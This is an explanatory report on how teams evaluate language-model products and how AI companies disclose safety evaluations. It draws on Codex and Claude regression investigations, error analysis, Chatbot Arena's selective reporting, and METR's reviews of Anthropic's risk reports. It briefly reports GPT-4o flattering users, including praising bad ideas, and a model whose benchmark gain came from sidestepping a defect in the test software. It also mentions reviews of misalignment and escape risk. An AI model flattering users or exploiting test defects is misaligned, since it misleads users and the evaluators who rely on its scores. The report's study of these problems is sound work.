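There are a few records of weaker complaints. In 2024, for example, users said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become worse. *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* (The Decoder, 2024) reports that Anthropic investigated, found no widespread problem and said it had changed neither the model nor the system that ran it. The complaints were probably a false alarm, though a year later Anthropic's evaluations missed real faults.

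OpenAI's investigation of Codex, its programming assistant, had a less clear result. Users complained that Codex had become worse around a model launch in September 2025, but the company saw no sign of this when using Codex itself or in its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a group of engineers who spent a week solely on proposing and testing possible causes. All OpenAI staff switched to the version customers used, and the team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and on past versions of the program.

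They found no single large fault, but they did find slightly worse results on some older machines, worse performance after repeated summaries of a long conversation, and a bug that made Codex switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They may also have missed another regression. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), a user's own account, describes one that had been in the program since October 1. The user reported it in January 2026 with a cause, measurements and a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI fixed it that month.

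An invented example shows how much the missing cases could matter. Suppose a company makes 40 launches and its testers say they are uneasy about ten of them. Two of those ten go badly, and so does one of the other 30. Only one warning in five was right, but someone who read only the company's three incident reports might think the testers are usually right, because they had warned about two of the three failures. The warnings were still useful, because a launch with a warning was six times as likely to fail as one without (20% against 3.3%). Under the earlier rule for weighing harms, a 20% chance of failure justifies a delay when a bad launch would do more than four times as much harm as a needless delay.

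No company has published real figures of this kind. A team can collect its own by recording every warning before each launch, including those it overrules, and noting a month later whether the problem appeared.

### When to delay, test or set aside

Before deciding whether to trust the evaluation or the person who disagrees with it, the team should ask that person for examples. An engineer can't test "it feels off" but can work with three conversations in which the assistant praised a bad idea. If the person can't find examples, a colleague who hasn't heard the complaint can try the same version.

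| Response | When it is justified | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the launch | No test covers the suspected fault, the person judges this quality well or has examples, and a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to undo | The head of customer service finds two replies that promise refunds the shop doesn't owe |
| Write a new evaluation and go on with a limited release | No test covers the suspected fault, but the harm would be small and easy to undo | A support agent finds the new prompt curt |
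| Set the complaint aside for now | A test of that exact complaint, on the same version and settings, rules out a decline large enough to matter, or the evidence has a better explanation | An engineer suspects that the assistant misreads order numbers, but it reads all 300 in a fresh test correctly |

A launch delay should last only as long as the team needs to write and run the test. Otherwise, a vague doubt could hold up a product indefinitely. If the product is already in use, the team can undo a recent change while it investigates. The team should reopen a complaint it has set aside if someone else independently reports the same thing.

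The rule calls for delaying GPT-4o because experienced testers were worried about the model's manner, no test covered it, and hundreds of millions of people would use the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. They don't attribute the cases to HH alone, but the cases suggest how serious the harm from an overly agreeable chatbot can be. If the testers really gave only a vague warning, OpenAI would first have needed to find examples. It could then have written 50 messages proposing bad ideas and counted how often the model praised them. Users noticed the flattery within two days, so a test that simple would probably have detected it.

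The rule would have helped less in August 2025. A single Thai word in an English answer justifies a test for stray characters, and the spike on August 29 was a reason to undo that day's traffic change. But vague reports about 0.8% of requests would probably have led to nothing for several weeks. The rule would at least have kept Anthropic from treating its evaluations as an answer to those reports, because the company wasn't running them continuously on the systems customers used.

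In the Claude Code case, Anthropic needed a new test to check users' reports of forgetfulness, one that included idle sessions and used the public version of the program. Setting aside BridgeMind's comparison was justified because it compared different tasks, but that didn't justify dismissing Laurenzo's complaint. In the dispute over lower reasoning effort, Anthropic's tests showed the drop in quality that users reported, and the company and its users disagreed only about whether faster answers were worth it. Another evaluation couldn't have settled that, so Anthropic needed to ask its users or let them choose before changing the default.

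The rule for weighing people's warnings would not have stopped the line that limited Claude's answers to 100 words, because Anthropic mentions no one who objected to it before the launch. Only running the broader set of evaluations before April 16, instead of after, could have caught it in time.

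## Why do results a team believes still change nothing?

A team can accept an evaluation result as true and still do nothing about it. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, where people collect evaluation data but can't turn it into improvements. Seventeen of the 19 people they interviewed described it, making it the most widely reported difficulty in their study.

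### What the 19 practitioners described

The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The participants were researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketing staff at organisations ranging from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Their products included a legal research tool, a voice assistant for cars and a system that summarises clinical conversations. Most participants built on other companies' models, so they could change a prompt or a search setting but not the model itself.

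The researchers sorted what these people did into ten practices.

| Practice | What it involves | Participants, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe checks | Trying the product informally | 12 |
| User feedback | Thumbs-up buttons, interviews, watching people use the product | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Asking lawyers or other specialists to judge outputs throughout development | 15 |
| Automated tests | Leaderboards, text-comparison metrics, model judges | 13 |
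| Extracting criteria | Turning "engaging" into something more specific, such as the quality of a storyline | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | Picking measures that colleagues can understand and act on | 14 |
| Building reusable tools | Replacing one-off checks with shared tests | 11 |
| Alignment | Holding workshops to agree on what to measure | 13 |
| Documentation | Recording definitions, prompts and past decisions | 6 |
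| Advocacy | Persuading colleagues to pay for evaluation and start it early | 10 |

Besides the gap, participants had trouble agreeing on the aim of an evaluation (10 people), defining what "good" means (13), choosing a method (13), and finding the computers and staff to run it (10). Earlier studies of practitioners had documented these four difficulties.

The counts are of people who described a difficulty, so they don't measure how often it prevented a repair. The researchers relied on participants' accounts of their own work and recruited them through professional networks, social media and conferences. Recruiting this way probably favoured people who already cared about evaluation and missed teams that had given up on it. The gap is clearly familiar to people who evaluate these products, but the fact that 17 of 19 participants described it doesn't mean that 89% of all teams have it.

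### True results with no obvious repair

Some results are too vague to act on. One participant's team gave a chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team hadn't found it patronising but accepted that she did. They still didn't know whether to change the prompt's tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. Another participant described a product that did something only roughly related to what the user had asked for. The engineers thought this was a bug, but the user was delighted.

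A thumbs-down is vague in the same way. The participant who worked on legal research said a legal research tool can go wrong in very specific ways, and a simple signal can't show which one occurred. Some teams add a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction, which helps if the real reason is listed.

Other results are precise, but nobody can trace them to a cause. Many products search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to a language model, with a prompt explaining how to use them. A bad answer can come from any of these steps. One participant said the fault is sometimes a combination of six things, and that finding it takes a whole separate set of tests. Another said it is very hard to improve a product that scores 4.6 out of ten if you don't know what caused the score.

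A team can also act on the wrong cause. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how an Anthropic engineer, Buleandra, saw a newer model do much better on a test involving database queries. Before reporting the gain to the company's researchers, Buleandra read the transcripts. The newer model tended to limit how much data its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Much of the improvement disappeared once Buleandra fixed the defect.

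### What to do about a score of 0.5

The clearest example of the gap came from a participant who worked on governance at a company that makes case-management software. The participant held a meeting to agree on what the company was evaluating, and found that the designers and product managers were talking about the user's experience while the AI engineers meant something quite different. The group chose groundedness, which measures whether the customer's own documents support an answer. The product managers could understand it, and it was the option people were "rejecting the least".

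The participant then asked the developers what they would do if the groundedness score was 0.5. They didn't want to answer, and the best reply was "we'll monitor for trends". When the participant asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered.

The choice of groundedness may have made this harder. An answer that faithfully repeats an outdated document is grounded, so the score can rise without the product becoming more useful. The group had also chosen the measure as a compromise, so nobody had much reason to defend it when a bad score threatened a launch. The participant from legal research described a similar split. The employer worried most about false statements, the technical staff about settings, and nobody could say what a rise from 80% to 95% would mean for users.

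Findings can also arrive too late. One participant said that when an evaluation reveals a problem near the end of development, everybody decides to launch anyway and deal with it later, which leaves the team "stuck with known issues that nobody's ever going to invest in". *Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026) lists similar warning signs: results that come in after the decision to ship, a dashboard without an owner, and a threshold that nobody enforces because someone has already promised the release to a customer. The post is a blogger's opinion, but it includes a quick check that any team can do, which is to name the last decision that changed because of an evaluation.

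Leaving a fault alone can be sensible if it does little harm and would take a lot of work to fix. But someone should make that decision openly and record what would make them reconsider. Nobody at the case-management company had made such a decision.

### Error analysis at Nurture Boss

The best-known remedy for vague results is error analysis, which means noting failures in transcripts, then grouping and counting them. Husain helped Nurture Boss do this for its apartment-rental assistant. The team built a simple viewer that showed each conversation next to a space for notes. A language model sorted the notes into types of failure, then the team labelled each conversation with the type of failure it showed and counted the labels in a spreadsheet.

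The team found this way that the assistant had trouble with dates such as "two weeks from now". It sorted the date failures into types and used tests for each type to measure its fixes, which raised the success rate from 33% to 95%. Overall, the team found so many problems that it needed several weeks to fix them.

A finding like "fails on relative dates" is much easier to act on than a low helpfulness score, because an engineer can reproduce the failure and tell when it is gone. The gain is also too large to be luck. Even if the team had tested only 30 date requests, the margins of error would be about 17 points before the repair and 8 points after it. But the new tests came from failures the team had already seen, so the 95% result may overstate how well the assistant handles new phrases. There was also no comparison team that spent the same weeks on repairs without reading conversations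 first.

*AI Evals* gives more detailed instructions:

- Gather about 100 varied conversations, and read at least 30 yourself before an AI system suggests any failures.
- Note the first thing that goes wrong in each conversation, because later mistakes often follow from it.
- Write down what went wrong for the user, not why. Guessing at causes slows the reading down.
- Include problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a missing tracking link.
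- Stop when new conversations no longer reveal new kinds of failure.

The two people who wrote the guide say they have spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects.

Software can do some of the work. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, describes an AI agent that updates the list of failure types as a person makes notes and picks the next conversation to read. He thinks the categories should still come from the person's notes. In *Claude's new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026), he and a colleague tried an Anthropic tool that suggested building a test of call transfers before they had read any conversations. It then combined four separate checks into one pass or fail, so a failed test doesn't show which check failed. But the tool was better at finding real problems on its own than any similar approach he had seen. Husain has published rival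 tools, so he isn't a neutral reviewer, but his complaint about the combined test is easy to verify.

Suppose the shop's team reads the 26 conversations in which its new prompt failed. In 15, the assistant announced a cancellation before the order system confirmed it. In six it misread the refund deadline, in three it was curt, and in two it refunded too much. Premature cancellation notices are the most common problem, but the two excess refunds may cost the shop more.

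### Finding the part that failed

Error analysis shows what goes wrong but not always at which step. *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 2*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests going through each transcript and counting how often each step does worse than a person would, to find the weakest step.

A team can also test the steps separately. For a product that searches documents, *AI Evals* recommends checking first whether the search finds the documents that hold the answers, and then whether the model uses those documents properly. Suppose the case-management company had found that its search returned the right document for only 60 of 100 questions, but that the model answered 95 of 100 correctly when given the right document. The search would clearly be the part to repair, so the team would know how to respond to a groundedness score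 of 0.5.

Reproducing the failure in the simplest possible way also helps. In the guide's example, a shopping assistant states the wrong return policy in the fourth turn of a conversation. If it makes the same mistake when someone asks only about the return policy, the earlier turns aren't the cause.

The shop could test for early cancellation announcements by replaying a stored conversation up to the point where the order system returns "pending". If the assistant announces a cancellation in 14 of 20 attempts, the fault lies in the prompt or the model, because the order system gave the right information. Twenty attempts are also enough to show a drop from 14 failures to one or two, whereas the shop would need roughly 950 conversations to detect a three-point change in its overall pass rate.

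Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one thing at a time and to record the change, the date, the effect and whether they kept it. One of their participants said that, without a way to isolate problems, it was sometimes easier to redo everything. But single changes can mislead when two parts fail only in combination. Suppose the shop had switched to a new model in the same week as it rewrote its prompt:

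| Early cancellations in 20 replays | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 2 |
| New model | 2 | 14 |

Restoring either the old prompt or the old model would fix the problem, so an engineer who tried the prompt first would blame the prompt. The team can easily test all four combinations of two possible causes, but six would give 64 combinations, so it makes sense to start then with whatever changed most recently.

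### Deciding before the run

Once a team knows its common failures, it can write down what it will do in response to each result. In *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, Eugene Yan says a good experiment defines in advance which outcomes would confirm or refute the suspected cause, and ideally includes a baseline for comparison. One participant in the interview study used system theoretic process analysis, in which a team lists outcomes that must not happen, identifies the hazards that could lead to them, and turns those hazards into requirements. Each test was tied to a requirement, so a failed test showed the team which requirement the product had broken.

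*AI Evals* suggests separate pass rates for failures that should block a release and failures that a team can tolerate. The shop could combine these ideas in a table like the one below. If several rows applied, it would follow the strictest response.

| Result on the 200 conversations | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Any refund that is too large or goes to the wrong person | Keep the old prompt until an engineer has repaired and retested the new one | Head of customer service |
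| More than four early cancellation announcements | Keep the old prompt and run the "pending" replay the same day | Lead engineer |
| The margin of error allows a fall of more than two points in the pass rate | Test 200 more conversations, and keep the old prompt if the result is still unclear | Lead engineer |
| More than ten curt or unclear replies | Release to 10% of customers and rewrite the instructions on tone within two weeks | Product manager |
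| A kind of failure that no row covers | Decide within two days and add a row | Product manager |
| None of the above | Release to 10% of customers for a week, then to everyone | Product manager |

The new prompt's 87% pass rate is above the shop's old threshold of 85%, but under the table's rules it is held back because of the 15 early cancellations and the two excessive refunds. The team should also count these failures for the old prompt, which may be no better. The release is limited because even with no failures in 200 conversations, the true failure rate could still be about 1.5%.

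Steve suggests putting back a fault that the team has already fixed and seeing whether the score changes, which is an easy way to check that a test can detect anything at all. The shop could put an old refund bug into a test copy of the assistant and confirm that the top row of the table would stop the release.

A manager can still overrule the table, as can happen with the thresholds in AI laboratories' safety policies. But the manager has to do it openly, and can't just promise to monitor trends.

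Practitioners disagree about how early to write such rules. Yan wants teams to define success before they build a feature. *AI Evals* generally advises against this, because nobody can predict how a language model will fail and teams waste effort on imagined problems. It makes an exception for constraints that are clear from the start, such as never mentioning competitors. The shop's rule on refunds to the wrong person is one of these, but nobody would have thought of a limit on early cancellation announcements before reading the conversations.

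No controlled study has tested whether any of these remedies makes teams act more often on results they believe. Van der Maden and colleagues drew their advice from teams that seemed to be doing well, including one that reported saving weeks by keeping evaluation records, but those teams may also have had better engineers or more time. A large company could run such a study by asking a random half of its teams to write down in advance how they would respond to a failed test, then comparing how many failed tests led to a repair within a month in each half.

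### Whether vibe checks are a passing stage

Twelve of the 19 participants began with vibe checks, and one called them "irreplaceable". Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement is a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should support it instead of trying to replace it. A model's answers vary, users can reasonably disagree about which answer is good, and familiar metrics often produce a number without making clear what to do next. The researchers also point out that practitioners in two earlier studies relied heavily on manual testing.

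People may keep testing by hand because they lack the time, money or training to do anything else, so their doing it is weak evidence that it's necessary. Most of the 11 participants who were trying to make their methods more systematic said they hadn't got as far as they wanted. The study also identifies vague impressions, such as whether a reply "feels right", as one source of results that teams can't act on.

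There is better evidence that personal testing reveals things benchmarks miss. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested models and 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from its benchmark scores. The researchers also studied 40 public comparisons of models and found that people tailor both what they ask and how they judge the answers.

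They then imitated this with software, which rewrote coding problems to suit four types of user and had model judges compare the answers from each user's point of view. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 won only 3% of comparisons with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on the original problems, but 77% on the personalised ones. When the problems were reworded without being personalised, it won 6%. So the better model can depend on who is asking. Because the judges were language models, though, the experiment doesn't show which model real beginners would prefer. Of the people surveyed, 83% were interested in tools to make vibe-testing more structured or automated, which suggests they didn't think the informal version was good enough.

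Anthropic treats reliance on intuition as an early stage. Its engineers write that teams get surprisingly far with manual testing, but that this stops working once a product is in use and growing. Users say the product feels worse after a change, and the team is "flying blind" because it can only guess and check. Claude Code's team began with feedback from staff and users, then added evaluations for concise answers and file edits, and later for more complex behaviour such as over-engineering. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, moved from manual grading to model judges that people periodically recalibrate. Anthropic says that teams without evaluations need weeks to test a new model, while teams with them can upgrade in days. These are a company's observations of its own teams and customers, without a comparison group.

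In practice, the two sides differ less than they seem to. Van der Maden and colleagues want teams to move from improvised checks to systematic ones, and several participants had started to. One turned personal likes and dislikes into written criteria. Another used an informal session to decide what to look for, then made a spreadsheet of responses for users to rate. A third, who worked on a creative writing assistant, scored prompts out of ten in a huge spreadsheet, but still judged each one by whether the character sounded like a real person.

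People still disagree about whether a team with good evaluations can stop testing by hand. It probably can't, because a new model or feature may fail in a way that no stored test covers, as GPT-4o did when it began to flatter people. But impressions don't reliably show whether a fix worked. A support agent at the shop can notice in an afternoon that the assistant has become curt, but the team has to count curt replies to find out whether a rewritten prompt has made them rarer.

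## What must be disclosed before outsiders can rely on a result?

The shop's team can read its 26 failed conversations and see what went wrong, but people outside a company usually can't. A customer, a rival laboratory or a regulator gets only a number and whatever else the company chose to publish, which is often too little to tell a sound result from a lucky or selective one.

### What a reader needs in order to check a score

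Suppose a software company offers the shop a ready-made assistant that "resolves 94% of refund requests". The shop should ask for six things before it believes the claim.

| What the seller should disclose | The wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and test date | The shop is buying the version that earned the score |
| Prompts, tools and agent software | The model will do as well in the shop's own software |
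| Number of runs, and how the seller combined them | The assistant succeeds 88% of the time, when it succeeds half the time and had three attempts at each request |
| The grader, and how often it agreed with people on good and bad answers | Every pass is a real success, when a lenient judge gave many of them |
| Excluded cases, and any other versions tested | The score covers every request, or is typical of what the seller makes |
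| Transcripts | A failure shows a lack of skill, or a pass shows skill, when the assistant refused or cheated |

Excluding test cases can change a score by more than its margin of error. Say the seller ran 250 refund requests, dropped 50 that timed out, and counted 188 passes among the other 200. The score is 94%, but it falls to 75% if the timeouts count as failures. Dropping them is fair if the seller's test computers caused the delays, but not if customers would face them too, so the seller should publish how many requests it dropped and why.

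The first five items fit on a page. Transcripts are harder to share because they contain customers' messages. A buyer who can see only some of them should choose which ones, since a seller will naturally pick good examples. If the shop reads 30 randomly chosen passes and finds nothing wrong, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 10% of the passes are mistaken.

### How much developers disclose

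Published benchmarks have often lacked these basics. *BetterBench* (2024), by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices, from design to retirement. Most didn't report the statistical significance of their results or make those results easy to reproduce. MMLU, a test of many academic subjects that nearly every laboratory was then quoting, scored about half as high as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. These scores describe the benchmarks as they stood in 2024. They also depend partly on documentation, so a well-documented benchmark could score well even if it measured the wrong thing.

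Safety evaluations need more explanation because readers have to know what a score implies about danger. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote STREAM, a reporting standard for these evaluations, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It starts with chemical and biological evaluations and covers six subjects: how the test relates to a real threat, how its makers built and graded it, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, how the model performed, how people performed on the same test, and how the developer interpreted the results.

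The third and fifth of these are easy to overlook. If a model scores 60% on questions about laboratory work, a reader can't tell whether that is alarming without knowing how specialists score, which might be 40%. And a low score is poor evidence of safety if the testers gave the model one attempt and no tools, because a determined criminal would give it more attempts and better tools. STREAM also asks developers to state what result would have changed their conclusion. A developer that can't name one probably didn't use the evaluation to decide anything.

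Major AI companies were becoming less open overall when STREAM came out. The Stanford-led 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored them on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Most of the indicators cover topics other than evaluations, such as training data, so the drop is only indirect evidence about how much companies disclose about test results.

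A checklist can show that a company disclosed its method, but someone has to see the data to check that the company counted correctly. METR (2026) saw the data for part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff about how they used the model, and its summary counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

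An ordinary reader could have objected to the small sample but could not have found the miscounted answer. The risk report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, and even METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### Publishing only the best result

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where the most important missing information was how many versions a developer had tried. Chatbot Arena shows a user two answers from unnamed models, asks which is better, and turns millions of such votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. The researchers found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27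 variants privately before releasing its Llama 4 models.

In the researchers' simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised a developer's top score by about 100 points. They also found that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights shared about 30%. Having more of this data could help a company train its models to please the arena's voters. In one experiment, adding arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

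The leaderboard's operators replied that private testing was open to any developer and helped developers learn what people like. They said that choosing the best variant had only a small effect on ratings, and disputed the paper's figures on open models. They pointed out that ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human votes, so the gain there might not carry over to the arena.

Rough arithmetic supports the operators on the role of luck. With 3,000 votes per variant, chance moves a rating by about 6 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score only about 13 points too high, and new votes after launch would correct that error. The 100-point gain in the simulation comes from real differences between the variants, and picking the one people prefer is a legitimate way to develop a product.

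But the choice misleads readers if the winning variant isn't the one they can use. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second in the arena. When the released version was ranked later, it placed around 32nd. Readers needed to know exactly which version had been tested, and how many others Meta had tried, so they could judge how unusual the tested version was. More votes would not have made the first ranking a better guide to the released model.

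### Private tests, late release and trusted reviewers

Full openness would solve these problems but create others. Once questions and answers are public, they end up in the training data of later models, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may contain instructions that its developers want to keep from criminals. Companies also don't want to reveal their training methods or customers' conversations to competitors.

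The most common compromise is to keep the questions private and publish everything else. This protects scores from memorisation, but outsiders can't check for wrong answer keys or ambiguous questions, which OpenAI found in a large share of the public coding problems it audited. Readers also have to trust whoever holds the questions. Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was supposed to be secret. In early 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see. The arrangement may not have distorted the scores, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it.

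A developer can avoid part of the problem by publishing each set of questions once it has a replacement. Outsiders can then find the old set's faults and judge whether its makers are careful. The seller of the refund assistant could publish last year's requests with their grades and keep this year's private. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the current set now, which would reveal nothing about the questions but let a buyer confirm later that nobody had changed them. However, outsiders would find a serious fault only after people had relied on the score.

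Evidence that is dangerous or commercially sensitive may have to stay secret for longer. In that case, a company can show it to a reviewer who publishes a conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this approach, citing information that could help malicious actors and commercially sensitive details such as those about computing power and training. The company says evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out holding its shares. In October 2026, it announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators.

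In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that trusted reviewers are enough. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Accountants can check a company's books in private because they broadly agree on the rules, while reviewers of AI risk are still working theirs out. Other researchers can't improve on a reviewer's judgement without seeing what it was based on.

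Cotra's objection is strongest where the evidence is hard to interpret. If a reviewer privately reports that a survey had one missing answer, few people will need to see the survey. But experts may disagree about how much AI is speeding up AI research even when they look at the same data.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI models do much of the work of building better models, progress could speed up so much that safety work and outside oversight fall behind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examined how much AI R&D had already sped up at the company.

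*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

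METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

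The interval rules out an unchanged pace only if METR chose the right analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The benchmarks were also becoming saturated.

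Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed, apart from a single jump. That argument is much harder to make when unreleased models are included. A company can therefore mislead outsiders about its rate of progress by releasing its models late, even if it publishes nothing false.

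### What Anthropic redacted

The contract allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions targeted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

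| Question | What a reader can check | What a reader can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Is progress faster? | The published index, its interval and the alternative analyses | Key intermediate measures and estimates of progress in algorithms |
| Is AI the cause? | METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and its warning that this is substantially uncertain | Most of the reasons for the guess |
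| Will the acceleration continue? | METR's general conclusions | Details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |
| How does Anthropic divide its computing power between safety and making models more capable? | Nothing, because Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion | The actual division |

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If faster AI development is the danger, it makes little sense to publish methods that help every other company develop faster. But the information is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell which consideration decided a particular redaction. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

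METR has no obvious financial reason to flatter Anthropic, and its conclusion was uncomfortable for the company. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This dependence on access is harder to remove than a personal conflict, because evaluators need access to do their work.

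METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Trusting METR to be honest therefore isn't quite enough, because a second team could honestly reach a different number from the same evidence.

People have already drawn substantial conclusions from this result. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the published finding to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Cotra neither worked on the project nor saw the unredacted text. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour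 has to grow by the square of the improvement in methods. Cotra also allowed for ideas getting harder to find, and estimated a speed-up of around 10 times, with a wide margin of error.

A small error in the estimated rate of overall progress produces a much larger error in the labour required. If computing power and methods contributed equally to past progress, making overall progress R times as fast requires methods to improve 2R − 1 times as fast and labour to grow by a factor of (2R − 1)². For R = 2, that factor is 9. METR's plausible range for R, 1.3 to 3, gives factors from 2.6 to 25, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The redacted evidence might have narrowed that range, but readers can't use it.

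Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and endorsed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full evidence. An easier step would be to give a second evaluator the same unredacted material and have it write down its estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates agreed, outsiders would have a much better reason to believe the result, and Anthropic would not have to publish any secrets.

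### A true sentence in the August risk report

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review covered Anthropic's August report, which had a public version and a fuller private one. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

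Brinsa compares the public and private versions. In public, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

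The public sentence may have been true, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would reasonably have taken it to mean that the company was well below the threshold. No estimate of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could have prevented the misunderstanding by publishing its central estimate with a range, which would have given competitors little help.

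METR had also reviewed another part of the August report, on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but METR had seen much less, so there was less to redact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. The lack of redactions therefore doesn't make this the more open review. Readers comparing evaluators should look at what they could see as well as what they had to leave out.

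### Outside auditors by December 31

Other large developers will soon have outside reviewers too. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced deadlines for commitments that six companies made in a September accord with the government. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce how it will introduce technical controls. The companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

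These pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. None of the five commitments Stan lists covers what an auditor may see or publish. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on December 31 with a firm that reads only what the company sends it and reports only to the board.

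METR's experience suggests that the contracts should let the auditor publish its conclusions without the company's approval, say where the company removed evidence and how much that evidence mattered, and list the requests the company refused or the checks it dropped. The auditor should also disclose who pays it and whether its staff are seeking jobs at the company. METR could tell readers about the redactions only because its terms allowed it to. Without that right, the public version would have made the index look like the main evidence.

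## Do safety evaluations change decisions about releasing a model?

An auditor can publish a finding, but the company decides whether to release the model. In 2025 and 2026, safety evaluations led Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards, delay some work and restrict who could use a model's most dangerous abilities. None of the results described below permanently prevented a model's release. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements, and the companies rarely disclose what they had planned before they saw a result.

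### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

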